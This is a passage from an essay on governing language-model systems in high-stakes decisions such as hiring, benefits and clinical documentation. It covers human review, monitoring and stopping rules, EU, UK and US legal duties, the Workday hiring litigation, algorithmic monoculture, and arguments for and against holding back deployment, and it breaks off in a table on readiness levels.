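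Even ordinary review takes a lot of time. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at a hospital in Kyoto, 17 physicians either edited machine-written drafts or wrote the documents themselves. Editing a discharge summary took 59 seconds less on average than writing one, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more. Referrals took longer with the drafts. A manager who expects large savings may give reviewers too little time to check the drafts.

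Reviewers also need to know what to look for. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI systems that write clinical notes, found that the guidance treats checking by clinicians as the main safeguard but is inconsistent about which errors they should detect. Asking clinicians to compare every negative, date and quantity with the recording is more useful than asking them to verify the note.

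*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI in recruitment, proposes a written contract that sets out which cases go to a human reviewer and what evidence the reviewer sees. The reviewer can ask for more information, override the system or stop the process, and the system cannot send a rejection without explicit authority. The office records the reasons for overrides and gives applicants a way to challenge errors. Zhao and Wei present this as a design that still needs testing.

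Giving people more authority to override a system does not always improve decisions. Zhao and Wei cite a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service firms, in which managers who appeared to make more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires on average. An office therefore has to measure how often overrides correct errors and how often they introduce them.

Auditors also need to know how people perform without the system. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit that found six omissions in 50 machine-written drafts. When six doctors wrote notes on the six affected cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the machine-written draft. Those items may have been minor. Without the handwritten notes, an auditor would have blamed the system for omissions that doctors often make too.

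Zhao and Wei recommend an experiment that compares at least four arrangements:

- a person working alone;
- a person who sees the system's prediction without reasons;
- a person who sees the prediction with reasons linked to evidence;
- a system that passes some cases to a person or asks for more information.

The person working alone is the baseline for judging whether the advice helps. Comparing predictions with and without reasons shows whether the reasons help people catch errors or only make them more likely to agree. Allowing the system to decline shows whether better decisions justify the extra work for staff. Zhao and Wei would assign the arrangements at random and measure decision time, correction rates, the severity of errors and whether reviewers rely on the system more for some groups. For a fair test, each arrangement should have the same total staff time. Someone must also establish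 the right answers independently, because a correction rate based only on the errors reviewers noticed would look good however many they missed.

### Checks in live use and a rule for stopping

A system that passed its tests can get worse when the vendor updates the model, a form changes or different people start applying. An office can catch this by having someone recheck a sample of finished files against their sources without seeing the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include files that the system handled with high confidence and nobody complained about, because unnoticed errors remain there. Zhao and Wei describe a UK Department for Education plan for software that checks job vacancies. Under the plan, staff sample according to risk, treat missed problems as a priority and take over when an automated check fails.

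An incident log records individual failures so that staff can find patterns. Each entry should include the source text, the output, the model and prompt versions, what the reviewer did and what happened to the person affected. The log contains only the errors that somebody noticed, so a fall in reports may mean that staff are checking less. Reviewing a random sample of outputs helps to distinguish this from a real improvement.

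These two safeguards protect people only if the office acts on bad results, so it should decide in advance when it will switch the system off. Suppose it tolerates serious errors in 1 per cent of files after review, rechecks 200 files a month and stops using the system if it finds six or more serious errors. The table shows how often the office would stop under this rule, assuming the recheck finds every error.

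| True rate of serious errors | Errors expected in 200 files | Chance of stopping in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 4 | 21% |
| 4% | 8 | 81% |

The rule seldom stops an acceptable system and usually stops a very bad one within a month, but it could miss a doubling of the error rate for several months. A lower limit would catch the doubling sooner but cause more false alarms. Adding up results over several months would also help. Some events should stop the system regardless of the error count, such as a wrongful refusal that puts someone in danger or an update that nobody has tested.

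The rule should name a person who can switch the system off without the vendor's consent and specify who will reopen the files it has affected. The office also needs enough trained staff to do the work by hand. If it has cut those jobs, switching the system off would leave claimants waiting for decisions, and managers would be under pressure to keep a faulty system running.

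## Legal duties and the right to challenge a decision

An office that adopts these safeguards voluntarily can drop them when money runs short. The law can make some of them compulsory and allow people affected by a decision to bring a claim against the office. But many of the rules relevant to language systems have not yet taken effect, and others do not cover systems that only assist a human decision-maker. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

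| Rule | Status | Does it reach a system that only assists? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Applies since 2018 | Only if the person relies heavily on the output |
| UK version, Articles 22A to 22D | Applies since February 2026 | Not if human involvement is meaningful |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, except for some narrow or preparatory tasks |
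| EU AI Act, Article 86 (right to an explanation) | Applies since August 2026, but relies on postponed definitions | Yes, if the system is high-risk |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Only if the output outweighs other criteria |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, if it materially influences the decision |
| US federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for the decision |

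### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations may still make such decisions if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires it or a law allows it. When they rely on consent or a contract, they must at least let the person request human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

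Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes most uses in which a caseworker or recruiter signs the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A recruiter who interviews only the people a system recommends might therefore bring the system under Article 22. A rejected applicant would still have to show how heavily the recruiter relied on the system, which is hard to do from outside the organization.

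Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restriction. Organisations may now make most decisions by software alone, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, reach a human and contest it. These rules don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. A glance at a score probably shouldn't count, given how closely people followed biased advice in the hiring experiment.

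### The postponed parts of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must manage risks, examine data for bias, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

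These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

For some systems the delay will be much longer. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a résumé ranker in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant design change. Vendors often replace the underlying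 LLM, so how long many exemptions last will depend on whether that counts as a significant change.

The Act also exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, provided they do not profile people. A résumé ranker profiles applicants, so it cannot use this exemption. The vendor of a program that summarises benefit files might argue that its product only prepares the caseworker's assessment, although an omission from the summary can decide the claim. Providers that rely on the exemption must register the system, but since the July amendment they no longer have to include a summary of their grounds, which gives outsiders less to dispute.

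Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers decisions based on a system's output even when a human is involved. The July amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. Until then, if a rejected job applicant cites the right, the employer can reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

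Some of the amendment already applies. Organisations that use AI systems, as well as those that provide them, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This could help an employer find out who gets interviews, which changing names on test applications cannot show, but the amendment does not require employers to check for bias. It also softened the Act's duty to train staff. Organisations must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

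### Three American approaches

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or classifies candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, so an employer that weighs the score equally with other factors is exempt. The audit must compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, but need not cover age or disability. The law does not limit how large the gaps between groups may be.

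In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It defines a use as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal, though senior officials can grant waivers. The memorandum does not bind private employers, insurers or landlords.

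Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the replacement drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as education and employment. According to a guide by the compliance company GLACIS (2026), "materially influences" means having more than a trivial influence on the outcome, and clerical uses are excluded. On that reading, the law might or might not cover a machine-written summary, because formatting an interview is clerical but selecting which of the claimant's statements the caseworker will see probably is not.

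Colorado's attorney general must write rules to settle such questions. The draft published in August sets out when AI materially influences a decision, what people must be told after an adverse outcome, and what counts as meaningful human review (Byte Back, 2026). The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October.

Colorado's AI law will let people who receive an adverse decision correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the law for exempting many organisations likely to use such systems and for not letting individuals sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law also voids contract clauses that would make a customer pay for a vendor's discrimination,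 or a vendor pay for a customer's (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### The Workday case

Older discrimination laws do let individuals sue, and one closely watched case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software that can measure how well an applicant's skills match a job. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Derek Mobley says that from 2018 he applied for 80 to 100 positions at companies that used Workday's screening. He is African American and has anxiety and depression. He sued in February 2023, alleging that the software had a disparate impact by race, age and disability, meaning it disadvantaged some groups more than others even if nobody intended it.

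Workday is not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether Workday could be liable. In July 2024 the court let the claims proceed. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Workday could plausibly be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. This argument depended on how much the software decided, so a vendor may be liable if its product rejects candidates, even if the vendor calls the product an assistant.

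In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as low, and the court can reverse its decision after the parties exchange evidence. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims.

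The applicants then lost an important dispute over access to the results of Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protected the results. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the purpose of legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege. The applicants also could not get the customers' applicant data from Workday, although some customers had told them to ask Workday for it. They won access to Workday's official reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools itself.

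On 22 June Judge Lin let claims under California law proceed as well. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she reasoned that Workday allegedly designs and runs the screening from its California headquarters, and that it is responsible for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable. She also allowed a disability claim alleging that software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. But she dismissed an Asian American applicant's race claim because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

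In the latest ruling, on 6 July 2026, the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates, but the rulings allow applicants to try to prove that it does.

### Advice for next time and grounds for a challenge

People need usable information to challenge a decision without years of litigation. One popular proposal is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output: "You would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher." Such explanations are easy to produce and understand, and nobody has to examine the inside of the model.

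Huang and Grote argue that such explanations serve two purposes that people often confuse, recourse and contestability. Recourse helps someone get a better decision in future. Contestability, which they define more narrowly than usual, means having information that gives someone a basis for demanding that a past decision be revoked. Information that shows a serious possibility of error is enough to require a review of the case, even if it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong.

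Suppose an employer tells a rejected applicant that one more internship would have got her an interview. She can look for one, but the employer is assuming that the rule was sound and that the software applied it correctly to accurate data. If the software had overlooked an internship already on her résumé, she would spend months making up for the employer's mistake.

The facts that help with recourse are also mostly different from those that help with a challenge. Advice has to concern something a person can change, such as experience, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns something they cannot easily change, such as race or age. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might report only the missing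 year of experience. Kenji would then know how to improve his chances, but he would not learn of his best ground for complaint.

Suppose an employer rejects Kenji, and either more experience or a different race would have changed the result. The employer may not want to report the second explanation. Recourse assumes that both sides cooperate, but a challenge is adversarial, and an organisation that can choose among true explanations has a reason to pick a harmless one. Giving the main reason for the decision does not solve this, because Kenji should be able to contest the decision if a different race alone would have changed it, even if experience counted for more.

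Providing every relevant counterfactual is hard because characteristics can matter in combination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With *k* characteristics that should not count, and one alternative value for each, the number of combinations to check is:

combinations = 2^k − 1

Three characteristics give 7 combinations, and ten give 1,023. Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. The counterfactual "You would have got an interview with a better test result" supports his complaint only if he can also show that the illness lowered his result and had too little bearing on the work to justify rejecting him.

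Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Kenji could ask about race directly. With an LLM, he would need to repeat each question, because the answer may change by chance. Their analysis also assumes that software decides alone. When a person makes the final decision, Kenji would also need to know how that person used the output.

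### An error in a summary the claimant never saw

Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find mistakes in the data, including mistakes in a summary. For example, the summary of one woman's interview left out that a walk to the shop puts her in bed the next day. Her refusal letter correctly says that she can walk to the corner shop. If it adds that she would have qualified had she been unable to walk that far, she may conclude that the office heard her and applied a strict rule. She would see the error at once if the explanation mentioned a day in bed, but the caseworker has no reason to mention a fact that is missing from the file.

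To contest the refusal, she needs to know more about how the office reached it:

| What the office tells her | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| Software summarised her interview and the caseworker used the summary | Suspect an error in the file as well as in the judgment |
| The exact summary the caseworker read | Notice that the day in bed is missing |
| The recording or transcript, in her own language | Prove that she mentioned it |
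| The rule, and the statements the refusal relied on | Show that the missing fact matters |
| Whether the caseworker opened the transcript | Answer the claim that a person checked |
| Who can change the decision, and by when | Ask for a new decision in time |

The general parts of data protection law may help her more than the rules on automated decisions. In the EU and the UK she can request a copy of her personal data, which should include a summary about her, and she can have incomplete data completed. These rights apply whether or not a person made the decision. But she has to think to ask, the office normally has a month to answer, and her time to appeal may run out first. Completing the file also does not reopen the decision. Colorado's right to correct inaccurate information may be weaker against omissions, since a company could argue that every sentence in the summary is accurate.

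An office could avoid most of this by sending her the summary before it decides and asking whether anything is missing. Some claimants would need the summary translated or read aloud, and the office could not treat silence as confirmation.

### Whether the duties work

The best evidence on compliance comes from New York. In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues searched 391 employers' websites for the documents that Local Law 144 requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated hiring software, and others may have decided that their software did not influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Because employers make that judgment themselves, an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation.

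Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who never learn that software scored them don't know to complain.

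Few employers published audits, but these findings don't show that audits are useless, because they don't measure whether the employers that complied treated applicants more fairly. An employer can also comply fully with the law by publishing an audit that shows a large gap and continuing to use the software.

The Workday ruling on privilege creates another difficulty. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias testing to keep the results confidential. Companies may test more willingly if the results cannot be used against them, but the people affected then cannot see them. The court noted that Workday had not given its data to a regulator, so a law requiring companies to file their test results would weaken the argument for secrecy.

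Industry's main objection to such duties is cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts warnings that Colorado's first law would lead technology companies to avoid doing business in the state. xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department moved to join the challenge in April 2026, three weeks before the governor signed the replacement. The EU's reasons for delay partly support the objection, because companies cannot prepare efficiently for an assessment when neither the standards nor the assessors exist.

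The objection is strongest against duties to produce documents regardless of risk, such as an annual assessment of a system that has not changed. It is weaker against a duty to tell a claimant that software summarised her interview and to send her the summary, because the office already has the summary and her address. Paying people to read the replies and reopen cases costs more, and an office that cannot afford this will struggle to correct its errors whatever the law requires it to publish.

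## The argument for holding back, and the objections to it

Most of these legal duties govern how an institution uses a language system, and leave open whether it should use one at all. The argument for holding back has four premises:

1. Output errors and bias are frequent in some uses of language systems and unmeasured in many others.
2. They fall on people who did not choose the risk.
3. They are hard to detect and to reverse.
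4. One model, or several similar ones, can repeat the same error across many institutions.

The conclusion is that whoever deploys a system in high-stakes decisions must show that it is good enough for that use, rather than leaving the people affected to show that it is harmful.

This argument also assumes that anyone who exposes others to a serious risk owes them a justification, as makers of new medicines do. A deployer can provide that justification with evidence, so the argument does not call for a ban. According to *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022), the justification must convince the people the advice is for, remain provisional, and come from an active search for as many different counterarguments as possible. A vendor that shows buyers only its best test results would fail this standard.

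The premises vary in strength. The third is well supported, because a claimant may never see the summary that misrepresents her, and a lawsuit such as Derek Mobley's can take years. The second is true of benefit claimants, who can't take their claims to another office, but less true of someone who chooses to ask a chatbot about a rash. As models improve, the first depends increasingly on error rates being unmeasured. The best models now answer nearly all easy questions correctly, but the emergency call centre in Ohio had no measured error rate for its translations.

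### One error in many places

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply to all three. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the number of people whom all three reject is:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1

If the employers share one model that always gives the same answer, all three reject the same 100 people. Each employer still makes 100 mistakes, so none of them would notice the difference.

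Employers that use different models can still make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more mistakes in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but when one of them misjudges a person, the others are more likely to misjudge that person in the same way.

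Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each ranked the same résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the employers used a random mix of LLMs, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, and human recruiters would have rejected them too.

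In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) separated agreement about qualifications from shared bias. They had ten open-weight models choose between two candidates at a time in 76 occupations, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models chose that candidate less than half the time. The share of candidates excluded rose from 5.6 per cent before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant to 17.3 per cent after it. The increase came mainly from closer agreement about qualifications, which employers want. But the trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of candidates over 40 and 14.5 per cent of younger ones with the same qualifications, and only bias explains that gap. The candidates were short profiles rather than full résumés, and the models were small enough to run on one chip.

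Evidence from real hiring comes from software that scores how applicants play online games, not what they write. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained data on more than 3 million people whom the company pymetrics assessed between 2018 and 2022. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendations, significantly more than if the decisions had been independent. When the company ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants would have had to apply about 25 times to have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being rejected every time, compared with 10 times if the models had been independent.

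Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, in which rejections followed the pattern of independent decisions. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the researchers in that experiment invented applicants who were about equally appealing, which left few weak candidates for every company to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, which may explain some of their repeated rejections.

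### Why repetition matters less in hiring than in benefits

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make the best objection to the fourth premise in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm, though sharing one changes who those ten are. When every employer has the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on down the list. Sharing a model even had a benefit in Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, where applicants who got jobs were more likely to get ones they wanted because they had several offers to choose from.

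Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year, since a decent one would respond as people gained qualifications and experience. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in many.

Their main argument depends on a fixed number of places, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. But disability benefits don't normally have a fixed number of places. If every office uses a model that omits the day in bed from claimants' interviews, more people lose the benefit and nobody receives it in their place. The same is true of missed diagnoses and asylum claims. The premise about repetition is therefore weaker for hiring, where researchers have mostly studied it, than for decisions about what people are entitled to.

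### Human decisions are wrong and biased too

A common objection is that the argument holds software to a standard people don't meet. Employers called back applicants with Black names less often long before LLMs existed, and doctors leave things out of their notes. If a system makes fewer and less biased mistakes than the officials it would assist, holding it back leads to more wrong decisions.

It is right to compare a system with people, but the comparison needs evidence. The fact that human officials make mistakes does not show that a particular system makes fewer, so the deployer still has to prove that it does. The comparison should also be between officials working with the system and officials working without it. If the system is expensive, a fair comparison would include spending the same money on more staff or better interpreters.

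Human decision-makers sometimes make the same mistakes as one another, so how much their errors vary should be measured too. This complicates a reply that defenders of caution sometimes make, that a person whom one official fails can hope for better from another because human errors vary. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared two dermatologists with two image-recognition models on 656 pictures of skin lesions. The dermatologists' mistakes overlapped more than the models' did, but only the models' overlap depended on skin colour. For the darkest skin, both models failed on the same picture 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent, and for the lightest skin 1.5 points less often.

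### Delay has victims

Holding back also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of a faulty system. Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *NLP for Social Good*, describe how language systems could help people who lack the time or money for mental health care, and pupils in regions with few teachers. Suppose a system would prevent 300 wrong refusals of a benefit each year and cause 100 new ones. Delaying it for a year of further tests would then leave 200 more people wrongly refused than deploying it immediately.

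This objection is strong against a demand for near-perfection but weaker against a demand for evidence, because without a test nobody knows whether the figures are 300 and 100 or the reverse. Karamolegkou and colleagues themselves call for cautious, supervised use in healthcare, and warn that remote tools may keep people from getting treatment they need in person.

The evidence required before deploying a system should depend on what people have now, and less can be required where they would otherwise get no help. An office can also gain some of the advantages early by using a system only where its mistakes do little harm. For example, software could pick out claims that look easy to approve and send them to a caseworker first, while all other claims go through the usual procedure. Claimants with simple cases would wait less, and as long as the other claims did not wait longer as a result,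 nobody would lose a benefit because of the software.

### Systems improve only through use

One objection to holding back is that a system may never mature if institutions wait until it has matured to use it. Developers can't foresee everything that real users will write. The Ohio call centre's system, for example, failed on Nepali written in Latin letters, a problem that a test on tidy text would have missed.

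Developers need real cases to learn from, but they can use them without letting the system's output affect anyone. An office can run a system on real files for several months, decide every case in the usual way and compare the results afterwards. This costs money and delays the savings, but the office bears that cost instead of the claimants.

People also learn less from using a system than the objectors assume. An employer that rejects a good applicant never sees how well that person would have worked. Hedden and Raghavan describe a similar problem on recruitment platforms. If the first few recruiters scroll past a profile, the platform may stop showing it and never collect evidence that the candidate was good. They consider this failure to explore perhaps the best objection to relying on one algorithm, although platforms can reduce it by showing some lower-ranked candidates.

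Improvements may also fail to reach the people who need them most. *Ecosystem-level Analysis* tracked commercial systems for recognising text, speech and images from 2020 to 2022. When one of three competing systems improved, it mostly corrected mistakes on cases the other two already got right. In one example, Amazon's system corrected 78 cases that all three had failed, but began to fail on 78 others that both competitors also got wrong. These systems are older than current LLMs, so the pattern may have changed. Even so, a buyer cannot tell from a higher average score whether the people whom every system fails are better off.

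### Judgments of immaturity soon date

Models change faster than institutions can study them, so a finding that they are not ready may be obsolete by the time anyone acts on it. Bowman (2021) made a related argument in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, that NLP researchers often understated what their best systems could do. In 2017 Jia and Liang had shown that small additions to a text could make the reading-comprehension systems of the day give wrong answers. The best system they studied scored 39 on one version of their test, and a model from 2019 scored 69, but researchers still cited the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models, and none examined a model released after the summer of 2019.

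Bowman thought it dangerous to claim that these systems understand nothing, even when researchers did so to prevent harm. The operator of a system is often not the person it harms. If operators can see that a system works but hear researchers insist that it understands nothing, they have little reason to believe those researchers' warnings that it is biased, even if the warnings are correct. Bowman still wrote that high-impact uses stood on "shaky moral grounds" because nobody had a reliable way to remove bias.

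Models have improved since 2021, which supports his warning about dated claims. Someone who relied on that year's research would badly underestimate how well current models read, summarise and translate. The improvement does less to address his worry about bias. In the name tests, bias changed direction between older and newer models but did not disappear everywhere. His claim about operators remains plausible but untested. He documented misleading citations but gave no evidence that they had made operators stop listening.

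Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Much of the evidence for caution needs these details. For example, Rickman's study of care records tested models from 2024, and the researchers in the Pakistani trial planted the errors themselves. Campaigners make the mistake Bowman described when they cite such studies as proof that today's systems fail as often.

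The burden of proof goes out of date more slowly than a verdict on the technology, because it doesn't depend on any claim about what models can't do. An office has to provide evidence about the system it wants to use now. If a new model does well in a sound test of that use, the office has met the burden, and last year's poor result is no reason to refuse.

### Who decides which uses are acceptable

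Someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether the use is legitimate at all. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) discusses this through a paper from a leading NLP conference in 2019. The 2019 paper described a model trained on Chinese court records to predict prison terms, and suggested that judges could use it to check other judges' sentences. It mentioned no ethical review. The researchers had removed the defendants' first names but not their surnames, and did not try to measure demographic bias.

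Leins and colleagues asked whether the conference should have published the paper, and who should have decided. The conference's rules at the time gave reviewers no ethical grounds for rejection. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, had since adopted a code of ethics, but Leins and colleagues doubted that it should act as gatekeeper or that it had the resources to do so. They favoured documents that explain where a dataset comes from and whom it could harm, and raised the possibility of risk assessments for new models. They also cited a case from biology, in which the Dutch government had made a virologist apply for an export licence before publishing research on a more transmissible bird flu.

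Controlling publication has become less useful since then. In 2019 a team had to collect court records and train a special model to predict criminal sentences, so reviewers could object. Today anyone can paste the facts of a case into a general-purpose LLM and ask for a sentence, without a new dataset, model or paper. Vendors, the institutions that use their products, and legislators now make the choices that matter.

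An institution should not be the only judge of its own use of a system, because it benefits from the savings while other people bear most of the harm from errors. Legislators have a better claim to decide for everyone, but they are slow, as the postponement of the EU's rules shows. In the meantime, an institution can at least work through the questions proposed in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) before it buys a system, starting with whether the predictive task is legitimate. The answers would be more credible if people subject to the decisions helped to give them.

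### Uses that accuracy would not make acceptable

Leins and colleagues also suggested that algorithms should perhaps play no part in decisions about human freedom. Making the models more accurate would not resolve that objection. To distinguish such objections from complaints about quality, one can ask what a person could still object to if every output were correct.

| Use | Complaint that accuracy would answer | Complaint that could remain |
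|---|---|---|
| Translating an emergency text message | The dispatcher got the wrong meaning | Little, if the sender knows that software is translating |
| Summarising a benefits interview | The summary left out a decisive fact | The claimant could not see or correct it |
| Ranking job applicants | The employer overlooked a better candidate | The employer gives no reasons |
| Proposing a prison sentence | The sentence did not fit the crime | A person who can answer for it should decide on someone's liberty |

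Institutions can remove the remaining complaints in the second and third rows by changing their procedures, but the one in the last row is about the use itself. "Accuracy" is also ambiguous in that row, because a model that perfectly predicted judges' past sentences would reproduce any bias the judges had, along with convictions that later proved wrong.

The public objects to AI both for its performance and on principle. In a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School, 2,357 Americans judged 940 occupations. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, they accepted automation in about 30 per cent of occupations with present technology, and in 58 per cent if AI became better and cheaper than people. Objections to performance fade as technology improves, but objections of principle persist, according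 to an abstract of the paper in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Still, at least 94 per cent of respondents accepted AI as a tool to support human workers. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose the uses of AI it asked about, but most of those who did would not change their minds if AI proved beneficial.

One reason may be accountability. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), five perceived qualities explained over 90 per cent of the variation in how acceptable people found different uses of AI: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. Better models can reduce risk and increase benefit, but they don't make anyone answerable for a decision.

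Surveys show what people accept, which may differ from what is right. An objection of principle can also harm people. If software reliably spotted prison sentences that were far too long, a court that refused to look at its output would keep some people in prison longer than they deserved. This is a good reason to let software flag sentences for a judge to reconsider, but a weaker one for letting it set them. For uses like flagging, a deployer can meet the burden of proof with evidence about errors. For uses like setting sentences, it also needs a moral argument that a machine should have that role, which no test result can supply.

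## Tests of whether a system is ready

To prove that a system is ready for deployment, a deployer needs evidence that the whole configured system, with its users and checks, is good enough for a stated use. Engineers have long rated spacecraft and military equipment on numbered readiness scales, and researchers have adapted those scales to AI. The scales help an institution see which kinds of test it has not yet done, but deciding how many errors are too many requires measurements and a judgment about harm.

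### From spacecraft to language models

According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the original scale, which had seven levels, in 1974. The agency adopted a nine-level version in the 1990s, and industry took it up. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to software that learns from data. The table gives the original levels in the short European wording used in DiSSCo's *Technical Readiness Levels*. It matches them to the machine-learning levels based on a comparison in *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026).

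| Original level | Requirement | Closest machine-learning level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | 0: first principles |
| 2 | Technology concept formulated | 1: goal-oriented research |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | 2: proof of principle |
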